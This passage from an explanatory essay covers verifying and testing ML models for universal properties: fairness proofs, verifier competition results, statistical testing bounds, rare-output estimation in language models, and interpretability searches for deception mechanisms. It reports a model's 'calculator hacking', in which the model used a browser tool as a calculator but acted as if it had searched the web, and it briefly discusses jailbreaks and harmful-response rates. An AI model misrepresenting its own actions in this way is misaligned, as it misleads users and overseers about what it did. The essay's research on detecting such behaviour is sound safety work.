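For the income data, the conditions cover nearly all real records but leave out almost a quarter of random inputs. A lender who checked only past customers would greatly underestimate how much of the input space lacks a proof.

The program can produce very many conditions, but a few cover most of the real cases. For the income and health data, the ten most useful conditions covered around 90 percent of the test records. For the German data, the most useful condition applies to people who have no checking account, have savings on record with the bank and have no other installment plans. Sex never changes the forest's prediction for them. Another condition covers people with no checking account who request between 250 and about 7,500 Deutsche Marks and whose credit history is not critical.

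These conditions are a global explanation of where the property holds, not of how the model makes its decisions. Each one is a readable domain D in which the property is proven to hold, so the lender could use it as the declared domain for automatic decisions. The main drawback is that the time needed grew exponentially with the number and depth of the trees.

### Results from the 2026 verification competition

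Researchers compare general-purpose verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 24, with 3,373 problems in total.

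The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it.

The difficulty of verification depends on the range of inputs a property covers as well as the size of the network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each property concerned limited changes to a single image. Problems that cover a whole range of situations use much smaller networks. In one set, the networks have a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs, and the property must hold over the entire state space of a control system. Attribute invariance is closer to these problems because it covers every possible applicant.

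The 2026 competition also introduced a new format for writing properties. The old one couldn't express a property that compares several runs of the same network, so entrants had to build copies of the network into one larger network, as Kim and colleagues did. The new format can describe the two-copy search directly.

#### Transformers

The competition's transformer problems use two image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers made them unusually shallow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The property to verify is that a given image keeps its label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per image.

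Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but these are weaker evidence than they appear. Under the competition's rules, a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

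For text, the competition has 1,080 problems based on user messages to chatbots, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a human. A language model converts each message into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies it. Researchers generated reworded versions of each message and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

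Those proofs cover the small classifier, not the language model in front of it. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Today's language models have billions of parameters, and none of the competition problems Ladner and colleagues describe involves proving anything about the text such a model generates. The verified circuits in the previous section cover only small parts of a model.

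### Properties without a formula

A verifier needs an exact definition of B(x). "Switching group changes the decision" is easy to define for tabular data, but nobody has an exact formula for "gives dangerous medical advice". A person reading a global explanation, however, may notice a problem that nobody had thought to define. The two methods work well together because a reader can get a property from the explanation and use the verifier to check it on the model.

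Another option is to define the property with a second network. In one competition problem, a network generates images of a car at a requested distance. No formula can measure the distance in an image, so a second network estimates it, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about the same image.

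A proof covers only the stated domain, and a proof that changing an attribute never changes the model's output does not rule out proxies for that attribute. If a counterexample describes an impossible person, such as a married man recorded as a "wife", an analyst can add a constraint that excludes such cases, which then becomes part of the claim. Readers can see exactly which inputs the proof covers, which is an advantage over a surrogate's fidelity score.

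Verification also requires access to the model's weights or trees. An outside auditor who can only submit queries can't do it, although the company that owns the model can.

### Rounding errors

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In exact arithmetic, a man with a score of 1 and no experience gives the hiring network h₁ = 2.5 and h₂ = 0.5, so his output is 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0. The network rejects him but would hire a woman with the same record, so the pair is a counterexample.

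A computer that uses binary numbers can't store 0.2 or 0.7 exactly. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.7 − 0.2 is slightly below 0.5. The man's output is then about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is above 0 and counts as a decision to hire him, so the counterexample disappears. In 32-bit arithmetic with rounding after every step, his output is 0 again. Rounding can also make a property that holds in exact arithmetic fail in the running program.

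Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the organizers checked inputs without tolerance and ran every counterexample on the same software version. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still received points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. This makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

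One solution is to prove a margin larger than any rounding error. For scores of 3 or more, every output of the hiring network is at least 0.4 above the threshold, and rounding errors in such a small network are much smaller than that. A verifier can also include rounding in its bounds, as the competition tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. If the domain is small enough, an analyst can avoid the problem by running the deployed program on every input.

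### Scale and errors in verifiers

Proving a property can still take too long, even for networks much smaller than a language model. One competition entrant trained six image classifiers to be robust and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 properties, including 14 percent of all the properties tested for one network.

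But coNP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases have become much easier. A well-known set of 186 aircraft collision-avoidance problems originally took seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Training can also make a network easier to verify, though it usually makes the network somewhat less accurate. When a full proof isn't feasible, a certified share or a list of safe conditions can still be useful.

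Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples. Another tool, SobolBox, reports a property as proved after extensively searching sample points, and its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound.

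A false proof is harder to notice than a false counterexample, so some researchers are developing verifiers that output proofs that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require such proofs in the competition.

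## Exhaustive and statistical testing

An analyst who can run a model on every input in the domain can settle a universal claim without a surrogate, a solver or access to the weights. The loan model has only 2,000 possible inputs. Running it once on each and comparing every group A application with the matching one from group B finds all five pairs that violate attribute invariance. If no pair had differed, the test would have proved that the model satisfies attribute invariance across the domain.

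The 2,000 saved answers also form an exact surrogate, though not a readable one. They are enough to answer any other question about the model's outputs without running the model again. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

Each additional feature multiplies the number of runs needed. Running all 10²⁰ combinations of twenty ten-valued features would take about 3 million years at a million runs per second. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens.

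The same growth makes it hard to check whether someone understands a model. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) require that a user be able to predict an interpretable model's outputs correctly. Checking this on every black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels would take about 10³⁰ comparisons, so they suggest first compressing each input to the information that determines the output. The loan model already receives income, debt and tenure in ten bands each. An analyst can enumerate the bands and ignore exact dollar amounts, as long as the model receives no other information.

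### Combinatorial testing

When there are too many inputs to test them all, engineers can use combinatorial testing, which chooses tests so that every combination of values of any t features occurs at least once. These tests are certain to reveal a behavior if particular values of t or fewer features trigger it regardless of the other features' values.

With twenty features of ten values each and t = 3, there are 1.14 million combinations to cover. A random test includes any given combination with probability 1 in 1,000, so 14,000 random tests would miss fewer than one combination on average. Some set of 14,000 tests must therefore miss none. For t = 4, the same argument gives about 177,000 tests, a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰ possible inputs.

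The guarantee fails if t is too small. Suppose an analyst tests the loan model with t = 2 and runs each application once for each group. A plan with 100 applications can cover every pair of values for income, debt and tenure by using every combination of income and debt and setting tenure to the last digit of their sum. Debt 9 and tenure 0 then occur together only with income 1, where the model refuses everyone, so the plan finds no violation. Adding 4 to the sum before taking the last digit would pair them with income 7 and expose a violation. With t = 3, the analyst is certain to find the violations, but the plan must include all 1,000 combinations.

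An analyst therefore has to know something about the model's structure to rely on combinatorial testing. In a decision tree with at most t tests on any path, each output depends on at most t features. A neural network can combine all its features at once, and the claim that a particular network never does so is itself a universal claim.

### The rule of three

Random testing requires no such knowledge. Suppose that each independent test has probability p of revealing the behavior.

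1. The probability that n tests reveal nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. This equals 5 percent when n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a model does not exhibit a behavior in n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the behavior's rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the behavior would have had a more than 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. After 3,000 tests in which the behavior never appears, the bound is 0.1 percent.

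By the same rule, an analyst needs about 3/p tests for a 95 percent chance of finding a behavior that occurs at rate p. In the loan model, 5 of 1,000 pairs violate invariance, so this takes about 600 uniformly drawn pairs. Drawing real applicants and switching each one's group takes about 30,000 tests, because only 0.01 percent of applicants have an affected combination. Drawing from the full list without repeating a pair takes only 450, but with a list that short it makes sense to check all 1,000.

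The bound doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so random testing is practical even for language models. But with 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, a bound of 0.1 percent still allows the behavior on up to 10⁹¹ of them.

Like a PAC guarantee, the bound holds only for the distribution from which the tests were drawn. If developers fix the failures and then rerun the same tests, finding no failures doesn't support the bound, because the fixes may work only on those inputs.

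### Finding a single bad input

Suppose that a model shows a behavior on exactly one of N inputs. Each input is equally likely to be the bad one, and the model's answers on the others reveal nothing about where it is. Then q queries find it with probability at most q/N, however the tester chooses them:

1. A tester may choose each query based on earlier answers. But until the tester finds the bad input, those answers are the same wherever it is.
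2. The tester's method therefore leads to the same sequence of queries in every case, up to the point where it finds the bad input.
3. The first q queries in this sequence cover at most q different inputs, so they include the bad one with probability at most q/N. If the tester never repeats a query, the probability is exactly q/N.
4. Choosing queries at random amounts to picking one such sequence at random, so it doesn't improve the odds.

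If exactly one of 10²⁰ possible inputs triggers the behavior, testing a billion distinct inputs at random has a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding it. A 95 percent chance of finding it requires testing 95 percent of the inputs.

Real models usually have structure that helps a tester, since similar inputs tend to get similar outputs and the weights can show where to look. Any method that beats q/N has to use such structure, but some models have none that a tester can use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code from which nobody can feasibly recover an input. If the model accepts inputs much longer than 256 bits, the claim that it never outputs a particular code is almost certainly false, but no feasible search would find a counterexample.

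### Very low failure rates

The rule of three also shows why testing alone can't establish that a system meets the strictest safety requirements. If a flight control system must fail at most once in a billion hours, demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 systems running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found during development, can't avoid the need for excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its requirements.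 According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Suppose that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next n are also clean is

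(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

which is just over one half. On this assumption, a lender whose model has handled a million applications without a violation has only about an even chance of getting through the next million without one. Greater confidence has to come from something else, such as the model's design or a proof.

Software that makes quick, separate decisions is easier to test than a flight control system. At a million runs per second, a small loan model could process 3 billion invented applications in 50 minutes. It is harder to make those applications resemble the ones the lender will receive. For a large language model, running enough tests is difficult again, because each one requires generating and judging a response.

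### Tools that search for discrimination

Several programs automate the search for violations of attribute invariance. Galhotra and colleagues built an early one, Themis, which estimates the score described in the first section from random inputs. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) notes that Themis is more efficient on systems that discriminate more. This fits the rule of three, since a violation ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find.

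Themis draws uniformly from all possible inputs, and *FairLay-ML* (2023) cautions that real populations are not distributed this way. For the loan model, Themis would report violations in about 0.5 percent of pairs, 50 times the rate among the lender's applicants. Its results can still be informative. In 20 of 24 comparisons in *FairLay-ML*, Themis gave the model that another tool had rated least fair a higher group discrimination score than the model that tool had rated fairest.

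Later tools look for violations more efficiently. Aequitas first samples at random until it finds some, then makes small changes to them to find more. Suppose it has found the loan model's violation at income 7, debt 9 and tenure 0. Changing one of these values by one step gives four neighboring pairs, and two, with incomes of 6 and 8, are also violations, so the share of tested pairs that are violations rises from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

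However, Aequitas still depends on random sampling to find its starting points. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) warns that both Aequitas and Themis can miss many combinations of features where discrimination may exist. A tool called ADF instead guides its search with gradients, which show how a neural network's output responds to small changes in each feature. *NeuronFair* (2021) describes a faster successor, EIDIG, and itself extends the approach to images and text.

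Guided search can produce considerably more successful tests. *Machine Learning Testing* mentions a tool that generated 3.72 times as many as Themis across 12 benchmarks. But the yield of a guided search doesn't measure how common violations are. Half the tests near a known violation may fail even if violations are rare in the rest of the domain. An analyst also can't apply the rule of three when a guided search finds nothing, because its tests are not independent draws from the distribution in question.

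### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so testing each prompt once may miss a behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

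Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing from a distribution in which the behavior is more common, then giving each case less weight to compensate. In the lender example, affected combinations make up 0.01 percent of applicants. A tester could raise their share to 10 percent of the sample and count each violation as 1/1,000. In 1,000 draws, the tester would find about 100 violations and estimate a rate of 100/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 0.01 percent. But the tester has to know which applications to favor.

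Angell and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to make harmful responses more common. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts.

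Wu and Hilton estimated much smaller probabilities in transformers with one to four layers. They measured how often random prompts led a model to output a particular token, choosing tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They determined the true rates from 4.3 billion runs but limited each estimation method to 65,536. Importance sampling, which searched for prompts that produce the token, worked best. Another method can estimate the probability without finding such a prompt. It records the model's internal activity on n ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which gives n² artificial cases.

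*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined how these methods fail. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and returned an estimate of zero. Every token in the test had occurred in the 4.3 billion runs, so reading those zeros as "never" would have been wrong each time. The recombination method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method treats a rare event as a series of more likely steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. It was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token.

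Other recent methods work with larger models and full responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at intervals and copy the partial responses that seem most likely to lead to the behavior. They weight the samples so that the estimate remains correct on average. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only prompts and responses. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long or repetitive responses. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so they caution that the results don't estimate rates in real use.

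### Forecasts for larger numbers of queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict behavior that is too rare to appear in a test set. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to it shows the behavior, and they forecast the highest such probability among many more queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test query.
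2. Take the ten highest values. For each value p, calculate n such that one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least p.
3. Fit a straight line between ln n and −ln(−ln p).
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in queries then reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.7 and 1.8. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7 percent.

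When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72 percent, and 34 percent of forecasts were too low. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, and the test queries always came from the same source as the later ones. Under their formula, the highest probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, so the method can predict when a behavior will appear but not that it will never appear.

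OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behavior with what the models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

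The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was apparently a difference between the simulated and real environments, which more samples would not have fixed. Sample size matters more for rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

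### Direct tests and surrogates with the same number of queries

Suppose an analyst can run the loan model 1,200 times. Testing 600 random pairs gives a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. If the analyst instead labels 1,200 random inputs to fit a surrogate, there is also a 95 percent chance that the inputs include a group B applicant whom the model refuses despite an income of at least 5. The inputs will include three such applicants on average, but the fitting procedure will probably drop them as rare exceptions and still return the rule on income.

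The analyst's data then contains a counterexample that the fitted surrogate does not reproduce. The analyst can find it by examining each input on which the surrogate and the model disagree. Running the model on those roughly three applications with the group switched would expose the violation.

When tests reveal nothing, the two approaches support different limits. The table shows 95 percent upper bounds on how often the model shows a behavior, assuming that the surrogate lacks it and agrees with the model on every input tested:

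| Use of q queries | Upper bound | Behaviors covered |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model directly for one behavior | 3/q | That behavior only |
| Fit a surrogate with half, test its fidelity with the other half | 6/q | Any that is visible in a single output |
| Choose a tree from a million candidates that matches all q answers | 17/q | Any that is visible in a single output |

If the surrogate disagrees with the model on some inputs, more queries can't lower the bound below their true rate of disagreement. For any one behavior, about 73 direct tests of the model without a failure support the same 4.1 percent bound as the best average fidelity in Craven and Shavlik's experiments.

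A surrogate can also help decide which inputs to test. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes symbolic generation, which approximates the model with a decision tree and uses the paths through that tree to generate tests for discrimination. As with extracted automata, the tester has to confirm each violation on the model. According to *NeuronFair*, how well this approach works depends almost entirely on how good the explanation is. The rule on income would help only a little, because it gives no reason to look at debt 9 or tenure 0. An analyst who tested only pairs with an income of at least 5 would need about 300 of them instead of 600.

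## Looking inside language models for the absence of a mechanism

A large language model accepts too many prompts for anyone to test them all, and today's verifiers work on much smaller networks. But the model has a finite number of parts, so some researchers have hoped to list those parts instead of the inputs. If a behavior requires a certain kind of internal mechanism and the model has none, no prompt will produce the behavior.

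### The hope of listing every feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, discuss this idea as a way to gain confidence that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive people. They study features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic". Each layer of a language model turns a token into a list of numbers, called an activation, and they treat a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. They write that a complete list of features would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", a significant step toward showing that certain types of circuits don't exist.

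Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a similar hope about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developers tried to block. People can now discover a jailbreak only by trying it. Amodei suggests that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

The argument replaces a claim about every input with a claim about every part:

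no part of the model belongs to a mechanism for B, so B(x) is false for every x in D.

Showing that a model has no mechanism for B requires a complete list of its parts and a way to recognize such a mechanism. The loan model shows why the mechanism can be hard to recognize. Its parts would represent income, debt, tenure and group, and none would be labeled "discrimination". The model violates attribute invariance because of how it combines these four ordinary parts.

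Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the absence of a "deceptive behavior" feature isn't quite what they want to show, because a model that represents the world will probably also represent bad behavior. They suggest the subtler claim that the features for deceptive behavior play no part in certain circuits.

Later work supports this caution. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features related to deception, power-seeking and bias in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are different. One feature responded to text about gender disparities in professions. By default, the model offered sentences about a nurse with both "she" and "he". When they forced the feature to five times its highest observed value, the model described "she" as the typical pronoun for a nurse. The feature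 can influence the choice of pronoun, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does so at ordinary values.

A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, but it makes the features harder to list than if each neuron represented exactly one.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and stores five features, whose directions are 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activation points in that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 and replaces any negative result with zero. If one feature is active with strength 1, its reading is 0.69 and the other four read zero. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at that strength, each of them reads zero, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.31. If that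 pair never occurs in the training data, training doesn't penalize these errors.

### Autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

Researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations, to separate overlapping features. Templeton and colleagues describe the method:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
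2. Convert each activation x into a much longer list of feature values fᵢ(x), replacing negative values with zero.
3. Give each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuild the activation as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a fixed list of numbers.
4. Train the autoencoder to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so that only a few are active at a time.
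5. Examine the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and give the feature a label.

The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It covered only the activations at the model's middle layer.

An autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts the output of one of the model's layers of neurons from that layer's input, so it imitates a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Researchers can replace all the layers of neurons with transcoders and trace how one feature influences another in the resulting replacement model.

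This replacement is a surrogate, trained to balance closeness to the original model against simplicity, as in Vidal and Ferry's general formula for surrogates. Researchers who report finding no deception feature are describing the replacement and the labels they gave its features. The original model may still have a mechanism for deception that the replacement lacks.

Researchers can make the two models' outputs match on a particular prompt by adding the reconstruction error back. But the error then becomes an unlabeled part of the explanation. It differs for each prompt, and it may contain the mechanism they are looking for.

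### Reconstruction error and rare features

Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so they may have left out up to 35 percent. The share of the model's behaviors they missed may be different, because variance measures the size of a signal, not its importance, and even a faint signal can change a decision.

The training formula shows which signals an autoencoder tends to omit. Suppose that a concept adds a direction of strength m to the activation on a share p of tokens, and that no other feature overlaps with it. Without a feature for the concept, the squared error on each of those tokens is m². With one, the best feature value is m − λ/2, and the average loss falls by

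p(m − λ/2)².

If m is below λ/2, representing the concept never lowers the autoencoder's loss. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so their autoencoder would leave out any isolated direction with a strength below 2.5. For comparison, they scaled the activations so that an activation with 10,000 numbers would have a typical length of 100.

Autoencoders are also more likely to miss rare concepts. Learning a feature for a concept that occurs on 1 in 1,000 tokens reduces the loss 10,000 times as much as learning one for an equally strong concept that occurs on 1 in 10 million. An autoencoder has a limited number of features, so training favors the common concept, much as a penalty on size leads a tree to drop the loan model's exception. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tended to need larger autoencoders.

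However, a larger autoencoder doesn't put all its additional features to use. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the autoencoder | Share dead | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | About 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | About 11.7 million |

A feature active only once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90 percent chance of looking dead in such a sample, so the sample isn't enough to distinguish a useless feature from one for a very rare behavior. Templeton and colleagues state that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack a rigorous way to tell whether it faithfully captures the model's computations.

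Researchers can miss a concept even when it does have a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists several other problems with sparse autoencoders. One is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A feature for deception might then be inactive during one kind of deception because a separate feature represents that kind. Another is that the features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed.

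### Labels that may not hold elsewhere

Feature labels depend on the examples people look at. The strongest activations often share a clear theme, while weaker ones can have a different meaning. Templeton and colleagues note that features whose strongest examples are openly hateful may respond more weakly to subtler discrimination, which someone who read only the strongest examples could miss.

Some feature labels remain accurate outside the training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, but a feature for hidden backdoors in software also responded to images of hidden cameras. This doesn't show that other labels are equally reliable or that this one is accurate for every input.

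*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what the usual evidence supports. A label that predicts when a feature activates on new text separates active cases from inactive ones in text of that kind, but it doesn't establish what the feature does in the model. If disabling a circuit changes how often a model refuses requests, the circuit affects refusals under the tested conditions, but it may not be the only mechanism for refusal, and the result may not hold for new jailbreaks. Similarly, Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers matched the originals on familiar sequences but not on all new ones.

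Correlated concepts are a problem here too, as postcode and group were for surrogates. Joshi and colleagues point out that a method can't recover sentiment and topic separately if they always change together in the data.

A label may be convincing even when the network it describes has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistical methods identified brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

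Researchers can also plant known mechanisms in a model and count how many their method misses, as the RuleSHAP study did for rules.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Barez and colleagues use the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the question of whether a replacement has learned the original's mechanisms or only reproduces its outputs. Two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so a replacement may contain features and circuits that the original doesn't have, or be missing some that it does.

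Barez and colleagues' main example is a search for "deception circuits". If the search finds none in the replacement, one can conclude only that the mechanism wasn't found there, which they consider far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical.

Better agreement between outputs would not solve the problem. Suppose two models give identical false answers to every question about a company's finances. One represents the correct figures internally but contradicts them in its answers, while the other represents the wrong figures. If deception means contradicting what the model represents as true, only the first model is deceptive. An analyst therefore could not transfer a claim about this kind of deception from one model to the other, even if their outputs matched on every input.

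Barez and colleagues suggest testing the mechanisms themselves with interchange interventions:

1. Run the original model on two inputs.
2. During the first run, replace one internal value with the corresponding value from the second.
3. Make the matching change in the replacement model.
4. Check whether the outputs of both models change in the same way.

Researchers can also train a replacement to pass this test. The test is much more demanding than comparing ordinary outputs, but it still covers only the inputs and internal values that researchers try.

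Barez and colleagues also propose developing a theory to bound how much the computations can differ for a given reconstruction error. This bound would have to hold for every input in the domain, like the error bounds that let a proof about a surrogate apply to the original.

### Probes that merge internal states

Researchers can also search for a specific distinction with a probe, a small program or classifier that reads a model's internal state. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a limit on what a probe can show. A probe's reading depends only on the internal state, so if two inputs give different readings, their internal states must differ and the model distinguishes the inputs. If the readings are the same, the states may still differ, because the probe may discard the information that separates them. A probe can therefore show that a distinction is absent only where it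 loses none of the information in the state it reads.

For example, suppose a model's internal state is (3, 1) for an application from group A and (1, 3) for an otherwise identical one from group B. A probe that adds the two numbers outputs 4 both times. If the next layer subtracts the second number from the first, it gets 2 and −2, and the model can base its decision on group.

Sparse autoencoders can also merge states. Suppose 300 features are active for an activation with 10,000 numbers. Fixing their values places at most 300 linear conditions on the activation. The activation can therefore shift in at least 9,700 independent directions without changing any feature value, as long as the shift is too small to switch on an inactive feature. The model may never produce two states that differ only in these directions, but someone would have to prove that before treating equal feature values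 as proof of equal states.

Comparing complete activations avoids the problem. If every activation at some layer is identical for both members of a pair, and everything the model computes afterward depends only on those activations, the outputs must be identical too. But this has to hold for every pair in the domain, so the analyst again has too many inputs to test. A difference between the activations also doesn't refute attribute invariance, because later layers may still produce the same output.

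### Studying neurons without a replacement

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition and don't need a replacement model. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata found that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

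If this approach also works well for language models, it solves part of the problem, because neurons are actual parts of the model and a program can list every one. We would still need accurate descriptions of what the neurons do and how they work together.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) finds that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. But a short description can omit a rare role. One of the paper's examples is a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, which someone who checked only the main label would not expect.

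Removing weak activations simplifies the network further. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model while increasing the loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9 percent. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. However, the simplified network is again a surrogate, and its average loss can hide large changes in rare cases. If every token initially had the same loss, a 2.9 percent increase could mean that the loss doubled on 2.9 percent of tokens and stayed the same on the rest.

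### Compact proofs

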